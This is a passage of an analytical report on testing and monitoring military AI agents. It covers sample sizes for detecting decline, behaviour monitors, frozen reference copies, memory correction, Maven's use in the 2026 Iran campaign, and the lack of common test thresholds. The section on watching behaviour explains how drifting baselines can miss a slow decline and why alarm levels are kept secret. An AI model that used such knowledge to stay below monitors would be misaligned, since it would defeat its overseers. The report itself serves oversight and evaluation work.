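It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent is fine. If its true success rate had fallen from 85 percent to 75, a comparison of 40 runs with 40 would detect the fall only about one time in five. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the number of runs of each version is

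$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 250$$

where *p*₁ is 0.85, *p*₂ is 0.75 and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. A computer might do the 500 runs overnight, but if an officer needs ten minutes to judge each plan, marking them will take her 83 hours.

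Even an average over 500 runs can hide weak spots, as the drone's overall score hid its poor results at night. Staff can work around the agent's failures if they all involve river crossings, but not if they could occur in any situation.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A tester who makes a new comparison every week at the 5 percent significance level can expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the agent never changes.

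### Watching behaviour

Success is hard to monitor continuously because somebody has to judge each result, so some monitors record what the agent does instead. For example, an agent might take 50 percent of its information from drone images, 30 percent from patrol reports and 20 percent from weather data in testing, but 30, 50 and 20 percent in service. MI9, one of the monitoring frameworks that Richard and colleagues review, measures such shifts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common, and in this example it is about 0.04. The agent's behaviour has changed, but using more patrol reports may be an improvement.

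Some monitors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which this approach detected sudden changes faster than fixed limits did, but they warn that it can miss a slow decline because the baseline falls too. If the convoy agent loses one point a month, it will fall from 85 percent to 75 in ten months. Comparing each month with the one before would take more than 20,000 runs a month to detect the first fall reliably. Comparing the tenth month with the original test would take the same 250 runs of each version as before. Richard and colleagues therefore want a fixed reference as well. They also want testers to keep alarm levels secret, since an enemy who knew them could try to stay below them.

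A frozen copy of the tested configuration, with its original model, settings and memory, can serve as the reference. Testers give the copy and the fielded agent the same sample of live tasks, so neither gets an easier set. Suppose the copy completes and the fielded agent fails 12 percent of the tasks, while the reverse happens on 2 percent. The agent's success rate is then ten points lower than the copy's, and about 110 shared tasks would be enough to detect the difference, fewer than separate samples would need. This advantage shrinks if the agent's answers vary a lot from run to run, because the two will then often disagree by chance.

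Comparison with a frozen copy has its own weaknesses. The fielded agent may have a record that a bridge is down while the copy still sends trucks over it, so a difference between them does not prove that the agent has got worse. Once their plans diverge, the copy receives no data on what its own plan would have led to. And if the enemy starts to mine roads that both rate as safe, both will perform worse and the comparison will show no change.

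### Finding the cause

If the convoy agent starts to avoid the eastern road, it may have learned of a new threat there, or it may be relying on an old note about mines that engineers have since cleared. Its routes look the same in either case. Richard and colleagues discuss ways to find out which part of the system is responsible.

Detailed logs can show that the agent read the note before it changed its routes, but not that the note was the reason. To investigate the reason, testers can replay a recorded run, changing one thing at a time. They disconnect the agent from live systems and feed it the recorded answers from its tools and data sources. If a change leads the agent to make a request that it didn't make in the original run, the recording has no answer. Richard and colleagues add that a successful replay shows that testers can reproduce the recorded run, which is weaker than showing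 how the deployed system will behave.

Testers can also alter the memory. They might run the agent many times with and without the note about mines, keeping everything else the same. If the eastern road reappears only in the runs without the note, the note is probably why the agent avoids that road. But an agent could have 500 notes, and testing each with 250 runs would take 125,000 runs, so testers need the logs to narrow the search. They also need to know where each note came from, which the system must record when it writes the note. Richard and colleagues find that developers rarely arrange for this.

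### Correcting every copy

Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may already have included the minefield in a summary, reported it to another agent, or used it in next week's plan. Current systems often fail to correct everything that depends on the original note. An old note and its replacement can also coexist, with no way for the agent to tell which one has authority.

Testers could restore the agent's whole memory from a copy made before the error, but the agent would lose everything valid it had learned since. Developers are working on methods that trace what came from a bad note and repair only that. Even with these methods, trucks may leave on the old plan before the correction reaches every copy.

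If every correction needed a new approval, the agent would spend much of its time suspended. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers agree a limited range of changes with it in advance. An authority might let the brigade update maps and correct notes, but require a new test before anyone changes the model or connects a new tool. It could also freeze the parts of the system that take action and let only the memory adapt.

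The authority has to guess in advance which changes are harmless, but a single false note can alter a route as much as a new model would. If each update is allowed to lower success by two percentage points from the previous version, ten updates could lower it by twenty. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last full test. Even with that limit, checking that success has not fallen from 85 percent to 83 takes more than 5,000 runs of each version. Nobody has yet validated this cycle of detection, diagnosis and correction in military command and control.

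### Testers in the unit

Retired general Jack Shanahan expects AI updates within hours or days and doubts that a central test facility could handle them "in the heat of war," Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He suggested that units could have their own qualified AI testers, perhaps with a special patch like those worn by graduates of Top Gun or the Air Force Weapons School.

There is a good case for this. People in the unit see failures first and know the mission, the ground and the enemy's latest tricks. If a central team takes a week to approve a correction, the unit must spend that week using a version it knows is faulty. Software development has already moved closer to operators. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how technical experts worked beside US Transportation Command staff during the war with Iran. A command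 that builds tools alongside their users will probably want to test them alongside those users too.

Shanahan said that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates, but he was not asking for less testing. He also said that fielding AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China would be risky.

The main objection to placing a tester in the unit is that she is not independent. Her commander may want the update by tonight and may also write her performance report. Results from different units would also be hard to compare. If one unit's agent succeeds in 36 of 40 plans on open ground and another's succeeds in 30 of 40 in a city, nobody can tell whether the first agent is better or its problems were easier.

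Testing agents on a common set of problems would help units compare results. Ten units doing 25 runs each would have 250 in total, enough to detect the ten-point fall if a similar set of runs existed for the old version. The agents would have to be alike, though, and those with different memories may not be. To keep approval independent, the force could let the unit's tester suspend an agent or narrow its use on her own authority, but require an outside team to approve any wider use. The right checks also depend on the stakes. Josh Wallin of CNAS, who spoke at the same event, said that software for personnel matters needs very different tests from a weapon. A unit might reasonably approve its own update to software that handles leave records, but not to a system that recommends targets.

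### Thirteen thousand targets

The largest recent case of military AI in use is the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the Pentagon and the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, other sensor data and information about troops, helps to identify targets, and presents commanders with ways to strike them. The Pentagon paused offensive operations after a ceasefire in April and gives 5 May as the operation's end, according to LaPorta (2026), in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*. Iran was still striking US forces in the region in late November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

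The table lists the main public figures. The count to 6 April is from the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. Gungor's *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026), Israel National News' *CENTCOM commander*, LatestLY and Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026) report statements by officials. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes The Washington Post.

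| Period | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 targets struck | The Washington Post |
| 96 hours | Over 2,000 munitions, 2,000 targets | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief |
| Just under 100 hours | More than 2,000 munitions, nearly 2,000 targets | Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander |
| To 6 April | More than 13,000 targets struck | CENTCOM |
| To 8 April | More than 13,000 targets, over 4,000 of which emerged during the fighting | General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
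| To 9 April | More than 13,000 strikes | Cooper |

The totals are broadly consistent. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. But officials use "targets" and "strikes" for the same number, although one target can take several strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the first day's 1,000 as targets that the military generated and prioritised with AI, which is not the same as targets it struck.

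It is also unclear how much of this work AI did. Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven's AI workflows "enabled" the 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but Cooper gave nearly the same figure for US forces as a whole. Stanley therefore appears to credit Maven with a part in almost every strike of those four days. He made the statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, arguing that a shutdown would harm national security.

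He credited xAI's model, Grok, with greater efficiency. The Washington Post had reported in March that the military used Maven with Anthropic's model, Claude. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described Claude as the only large AI model then working on the Pentagon's classified systems. Maven may have used the two models in different parts of the system or at different times. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't match the results to a tested configuration.

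The Pentagon was already replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. A new model inside Maven is a declared change that should lead to a retest, and the Pentagon's rule that it must adopt new models within 30 days of release will make such changes routine. No retest results seem to be public.

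### Why the counts are no measure of accuracy

If 99 percent of the 13,000 targets were what planners believed them to be, about 130 were not. At 90 percent, about 1,300 were not. The count would be 13,000 in both cases, so an analyst would have to know what was at each location to measure accuracy. To measure what AI contributed, she would also need to know which targets it proposed, how often officers rejected its proposals, and how often staff without AI make the same mistakes.

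Faster strikes could be more accurate or less. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the next strike could follow in under four hours. A mobile missile launcher may be gone by the next day, so a faster strike is more likely to hit it. But speed also leaves less time to discover that a building's use has changed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) includes outdated coordinates in its account of a strike on a school in Minab. Members of Congress had asked what part AI played, but had no public answer when the article appeared in March. The strike is not evidence that AI chose the target. However, a count of targets struck can include strikes at outdated coordinates.

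Very little outcome data is public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Newsmax. Nieberg and Slayton (2026), in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury*, report from an Inspector General's review that the Pentagon also classified the operation's goals. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its results with what it was meant to achieve. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports how many people use the system, but they may use it because their headquarters does, so the figure does not show how well it works.

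Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said one AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". He may well be right, but a tester would want to know how many aircraft were in danger and how many crews would have escaped without the tool.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that forces use them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If so, Maven could do little to win the war and still meet its specification, and a tester who measured only targets per hour would have graded it highly.

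The closest thing to independent outcome data on Maven comes from Somalia, where an earlier version was used. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm there increased when AI came into use, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against assuming that AI makes targeting safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change too. It also can't be used to estimate an error rate for Iran in 2026.

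The Pentagon could produce much better evidence without publishing its target lists. Investigators with security clearances could pick 300 strikes at random and record which version of the system was in use, what it recommended, what the officer decided and what the weapon hit. If 15 of the 300 hit something other than the intended kind of target, the error rate across the campaign's 13,000 strikes would probably be between 3 and 8 percent, or roughly 400 to 1,050 strikes. Investigators would not be able to identify everything that was hit, and they would have to report the unidentified cases separately instead of counting them as successes.

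## Official reviews: the missing common testing baseline

Suppose investigators did sample 300 of the strikes on Iran and found that 15 had hit something other than the intended kind of target. CENTCOM would have an error rate of 5%, but it would not know whether a targeting system with that rate should stay in service. The main US, British and European documents on testing military AI don't give an acceptable rate. Officials have written extensively since 2023 about how to test AI, and some of that guidance is binding, but they have left individual programmes to set the pass marks.

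### The Air Force's review

The Department of the Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, whether its test centre could test AI rigorously under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The Academies' committee also had to compare the department's methods with industry's, study how enemies might corrupt AI systems, and suggest research that could help detect and limit the damage. It interviewed the Air Force's testing leaders, heard from other speakers and examined Project Maven, which began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System.

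The committee's full report, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes the department's AI testing as largely "ad hoc and bespoke". The department had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or for measuring how well people and AI work together. DOT&E had not yet issued formal Pentagon-wide guidance on AI. Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to impose changes across the department, so the committee recommended appointing a senior official to do so.

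Although testing was "ad hoc", the committee found that most projects followed sound commercial practice, each in its own way. The Air Force also had little AI in service to test. The National Academies cite an April 2021 count in which research and development budgets paid for 74 of the Air Force's 80 AI projects. The findings, now three years old, therefore describe a service at an early stage of adopting AI. They are good evidence that common rules were missing, because the committee asked the people who would have used them. The committee did not measure how the lack of common rules affected operators.

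Its most awkward finding was that testers did not know which requirements to test AI against. The Army required the Q-53 radar to run for 185 hours between aborts, and testers measured the hours. But an AI system's performance can change with every update, and its users may not know what to ask for. According to the National Academies, speakers repeatedly told the committee that requirements must reflect what operators need, but acknowledged that such requirements are hard to write.

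### A binding manual with no pass marks

DOT&E supplied the missing guidance in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on the same day as its parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational testing in general. The manual is binding on every part of the department, including secret programmes. DOT&E must approve any exception for systems on its oversight list.

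The manual covers test methods in detail. Testers must keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that includes some conditions missing from the training data. Programme managers must get testers access to the training data and to the model's technical details, which vendors often want to withhold. Test plans must state when and how developers retrain the model, and how any change in performance relates to earlier tests. Programmes also need a plan for monitoring the system and criteria for testing it again after fielding. A programme that met these requirements would already have much of what it needs to write an approval that expires.

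The manual is looser about measures. A test plan must include some, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and tailor others to the mission, but the manual sets no minimum values. Developers are expected to repeat training until the model reaches the performance defined in its requirements. Testers therefore have to rely on the requirements for minimum values, and the requirements are where the National Academies committee found the problem.

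Its scope is a more serious weakness. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", though DOT&E intends to extend it once test procedures for these mature. Reinforcement learning produced the AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and generative AI includes the language models in Maven. So the manual fits a frozen image classifier well but leaves out many of the systems that are hardest to test. The general rules on operational testing still apply to those systems if the Pentagon buys them through its usual acquisition system.

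The Department of Defense guidebooks of 2025 go into more detail, including about dataset checks, but they are only advisory. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, describes the guidebook on autonomous systems as offering "focused guidance and recommended practices".

Britain's JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, binds the ministry's own teams. It sets out who is responsible for an AI project and what they must do to show that the project meets the ministry's ethical principles. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper makes non-binding recommendations to member states.

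| Document | Methods | Measures | Common thresholds | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Required, mainly for supervised learning | Some named, others left to programmes | None | Binds the Pentagon |
| Pentagon guidebooks, 2025 | Recommended | Suggested | None | Advice |
| JSP 936 | Duties and process | Left to projects | None | Binds the UK ministry |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Recommended | Suggested | None | Advice |

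### Fewer testers, faster adoption

Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the office that wrote it, by about half. His May 2025 memo said a review had found redundant work in the office. It left DOT&E with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. DOT&E still has to rule on exceptions to the manual, and somebody has to write the missing procedures for generative AI. The cuts probably slow both tasks, though no public data show by how much.

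Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then put speed first. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), quotes the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It also provides for a board that can waive non-statutory requirements.

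Shanahan's point about AI going stale is a reasonable argument for the 30-day rule. But the rule sets a deadline for adoption without requiring a minimum amount of testing first. A computer can run thousands of cases in a month, but tests with operators take longer. If each operator needs 33 hours to see enough errors from a model that is right 99 percent of the time, thirty operators would need about 1,000 hours for one release, and about 12,000 hours a year if a new model arrived every month.

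The board could presumably waive parts of the manual, which is department policy, but not the operational tests that statute requires for major programmes. Section 1061 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give the reason and expected duration. Based on Basumallik and colleagues' description, waiving the testing manual alone would not seem to trigger this requirement.

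The pressure for speed continued in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

### A common test harness

An evaluation harness is software that runs any model through the same tests and records the results in the same form. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, asked companies to propose one. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, is a partnership with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and would include benchmarks written for government work.

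Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for a common testing baseline. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that popular language model tests use fixed questions, whereas military staff face uncertain problems that change during the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, particularly for open-ended or adaptive uses. It proposes a central benchmarking hub led by the DIU and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

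According to the journalist Michael Peck, the DIU wants the harness to work with any contractor's model and give no vendor an advantage. It should simulate failing networks and launch automated attacks on the model. It should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same missions, which would give every programme a measured baseline.

Suppose staff alone solve 80 of 100 planning problems, the AI alone solves 85, and staff with the AI solve 83. The DIU wants to know whether the team does better than both people alone and AI alone, and this team does worse than the AI alone. But a commander whose rules require a human decision would still solve three more problems by adding the AI. The harness can produce all three scores, but someone has to decide which comparison to judge the team by.

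The DIU also wants the system to establish what a good score is. As with the grading schemes, a contractor can supply the failure rates, but the armed forces must decide how much failure they can tolerate. CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices discuss measures with testers and operators early and keep revising them, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in operations.

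### What Congress has required

Congress ordered a common framework in the same defence policy act, which became law in December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) puts the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of a team from across the department. By June 2027 the team must complete a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and documentation rules. By January 2028 the Pentagon must have used it to assess all its major AI systems.

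This comes closer to a testing baseline than anything else so far, and it binds the Pentagon, but Congress wrote no performance thresholds into it. Basumallik and colleagues find that omission partly understandable, because figures in a law go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms, such as "governance structures", and of the timetable. If one supplier released a new model every two months and the Pentagon adopted each within 30 days, about eight would enter service between the act's passage and the framework's deadline.

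The act requires the framework to include "time periods for validating" AI models, a phrase that could matter a great deal for adaptive systems. If the team reads it as how long a validation lasts, every approval could have an expiry date. It could equally mean how long a programme may take to validate a model, which would not address drift.

The definition of a major system leaves gaps because it requires at least 500 users a year and excludes undeployed systems in research or testing. If the Army put an AI classifier into 90 radars with crews of five, it would have 450 users and the act would not oblige anyone to assess it, while a personnel system with thousands of users could qualify. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models, and could use these to cover dangerous systems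 with few users.

Lawfare reports that section 6603 of the act also requires risk-based testing standards for the intelligence agencies' common uses of AI. For fiscal year 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a national repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. These would make tests easier to arrange but would not define what counts as a pass.

### Ten projects out of 378

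In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Auditors surveyed ten of them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four said the project's requirements did not align with the policy's tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

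The tenets come from a 2021 memo. "It's not a department instruction," GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ, although people who build AI for the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. DoD Manual 5000.101 is binding and does require a monitoring plan. The three projects may fall outside the manual or be too new to have a test plan, since Czyz said some of the ten were at an early stage. But operators can take little reassurance from a common rule if the people building a system do not know whether it applies to them.

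Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

GAO's findings on the oversight office are firmer because they rest on the department's own records. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan were incomplete in April 2026. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts and expected to fill no more during a reorganisation. The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The head of the office that contains the division must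 deliver the common framework by June 2027. Other offices will contribute, but the division's staffing is not encouraging.

The Pentagon can impose common terms on AI suppliers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance from autumn 2026 that makes the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" for language models mandatory in contracts. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output, and buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty, but the rules as reported set no acceptable error rate.

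### Two detectors that both score 90 percent

Without common measures, test results from different programmes are hard to compare. Suppose two offices test vehicle detectors on drone video that contains 100 enemy vehicles. Detector A finds 90 of them and makes 30 false reports. Detector B finds 75 and makes 8 false reports. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds:

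$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{vehicles found}}{\text{vehicles found} + \text{false reports}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{vehicles found}}{\text{all vehicles}}$$

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 75% | 90% |
| Detector B | 90% | 75% |

The first office can report its recall and the second its precision, so both can truthfully claim 90 percent. The manual lists both measures but does not require the offices to feature the same one on the front page. If a common rule required at least 80 percent precision and 85 percent recall on the same video, both detectors would fail. Such a rule may be too strict or too lenient, but a tester could apply it and a commander understand it.

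This kind of confusion is almost certain wherever programmes choose their own measures and data. Its effect on operators is much less certain. When testers can't tell a unit what is good enough, the unit could plausibly run its own trials, rely on the system too much, or work around it, but there is little public evidence of any of these.

Users can find their own trials of a system persuasive. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 against a jet flown by an experienced pilot. When the aircraft reached the lowest permitted height, the AI climbed and went straight back into the manoeuvre. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), he concludes that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least", and would beat one who was inexperienced or tired. If the flight counts as one trial, a success demonstrates only 10 percent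 reliability at 90 percent confidence. Kendall also wants the Air Force to test such tools and let operators practise with them extensively, so he was not proposing to rely on his flight alone. But a squadron with no agreed testing standard might rely on a similar trial.

Crews have relied too much on machines, as with Patriot, and have rejected correct output, as on the Vincennes. Both systems went into service under conventional testing, and their crews still misjudged them. The two cases therefore don't show what happens when a testing baseline for AI is missing. If anything, they suggest that a baseline must cover the people using the machine as well as the machine itself.

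The National Academies attribute aircrews' trust in conventional equipment to both familiarity and good testing, but because the two developed together, this example does not show which matters more. If testing does, a good new standard could help operators trust AI at once, but if familiarity does, the standard will do little for their trust until they have used AI for several years.

No published study seems to have measured how a common baseline affects operators, and neither the National Academies committee nor GAO set out to do so. The West Point experiment comes closest. Cadets followed an adviser more often when they read that it was well tested, but the experiment did not compare a common standard with a local one. To make that comparison, researchers could give several units the same detector with the same test results. Half the units would learn how it performed against a standard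 that applied to all detectors, and the other half would see only the programme's own report. The researchers would then count how often each half accepted the detector's errors and rejected its correct reports.

A U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, might produce some relevant data. It would require the Pentagon to begin assessing AI's effects on human performance by August 2027, with a focus on whether people keep their skills and stay ready for operations.

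### The engineer's trust and the operator's

Engineers and operators mean different things by trust, which is part of the difficulty. The National Academies use "justified confidence" instead of yes-or-no trust. This confidence grows as developers, testers and users learn a system's limits, but an operator under attack has to decide right away whether to use the system.

Speakers at an Air Force conference in September 2026 described the same problem from the operator's side. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, on defending against mass drone attacks that leave the crew only seconds to respond. To fire a directed-energy weapon and save their scarce interceptors, the crew must know that it will stop the drones. Hiatt says building this trust is "not science fiction. It's physics fact." He wants people to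 approve each step at first, and later only to start the process.

Hiatt's company makes such weapons, so he has an interest in operators trusting them. Knowing from physics how much energy disables a drone's electronics doesn't establish that the AI has correctly separated enemy drones from friendly ones. Correct identification matters more as people become less involved in the process. The panellists conceded that it is hard to build trust while the industry is still working out its own AI policies.

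A tester's graded figure can still help the operator decide. Suppose tests show that the weapon has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, and that each interceptor always destroys its target. If 20 drones attack, about two will get past the weapon on average. A crew that keeps four interceptors in reserve for those has about a 96 percent chance of stopping the whole attack. The crew can press the button and save its other interceptors. But if the weapon really stops only 70 percent of drones, the same reserve is enough only about 24 percent of the time, so the crew needs an accurate figure to decide well.

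Official documents mix the two meanings of trust. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". A crew that was confident in a bad system would do well on this item. The manual guards against that by also having testers evaluate whether users can predict the system's behaviour and react when it does something unexpected. DARPA described its Air Combat Evolution programme as a way to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust, according to the National Academies. Increasing and calibrating trust conflict if pilots already trust an agent more than it deserves, because calibrating their trust then means lowering it.

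Tucker (2026) argues in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. All of these would probably help, but an airman can become comfortable with an agent that is getting worse. The training should therefore include cases where the agent fails and the airman has to notice.

### One baseline or several

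Some people in defence have good reasons to be wary of a common baseline. The National Academies warn that treating AI requirements like those for hardware would probably cause unnecessary delays. A narrow requirement could also lead testers to reject a system that performed better than expected, but in a way the requirement did not mention. Project Maven avoided writing new requirements. It searched the Pentagon's databases for needs that units had already stated, such as faster analysis of drone video, and matched commercial software to them.

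A single standard would also suit very few systems. If every system had to show 99.9 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, a tool that summarises leave requests would need 2,302 trials without a failure. A standard low enough for that tool would be far too low for a weapon.

The answer is to set a baseline for each class of use. Congress has already moved the Pentagon in this direction by requiring its framework to match the level of assessment to the risk of the use. The table illustrates this with invented requirements. The number of trials comes from the zero-failure formula at 90 percent confidence.

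| Use | Human check | Minimum reliability | Faultless trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise leave requests | A clerk reads the request | 90% | 22 |
| Suggest supply routes | A planner checks every route | 95% | 45 |
| Propose targets | An officer has a few minutes | 99% | 230 |
| Steer an armed drone near friendly troops | Nobody can react in time | 99.9% | 2,302 |

The classes need to reflect what happens when the system fails. The National Academies divide AI into single elements such as a route planner, independent systems such as Maven, and joint systems in which person and machine depend on each other. This division helps in choosing test methods, since only the joint systems need extensive tests of how person and machine share a task. It is less useful for setting thresholds, because the examples of single elements include both route planning and target detection, and a bad route for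 a supply lorry usually matters less than a wrong target.

Class-based standards need not slow adoption much. Most software would fall into the lower classes and need few trials, and programmes in the same class could share datasets and test tools. The framework must also let the Pentagon reuse other agencies' assessments, which could spare it some work on commercial models. Weapons would take longer to approve. Their sponsors might ask for a waiver under the January strategy, but a published minimum would at least show which requirements they wanted to skip.

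Programme offices would have an incentive to claim a low class. An office could describe a system that proposes targets as a planning aid and test it 45 times instead of 230. Someone outside the programme should therefore assign the class, based on how the unit uses the system as well as on what the developer wrote. Uses also change after approval. If an intelligence section starts feeding patrol reports into the leave-request tool and picking targets from its summaries, the tool has moved up two classes, and its 22 trials on leave requests do not count towards the 230.
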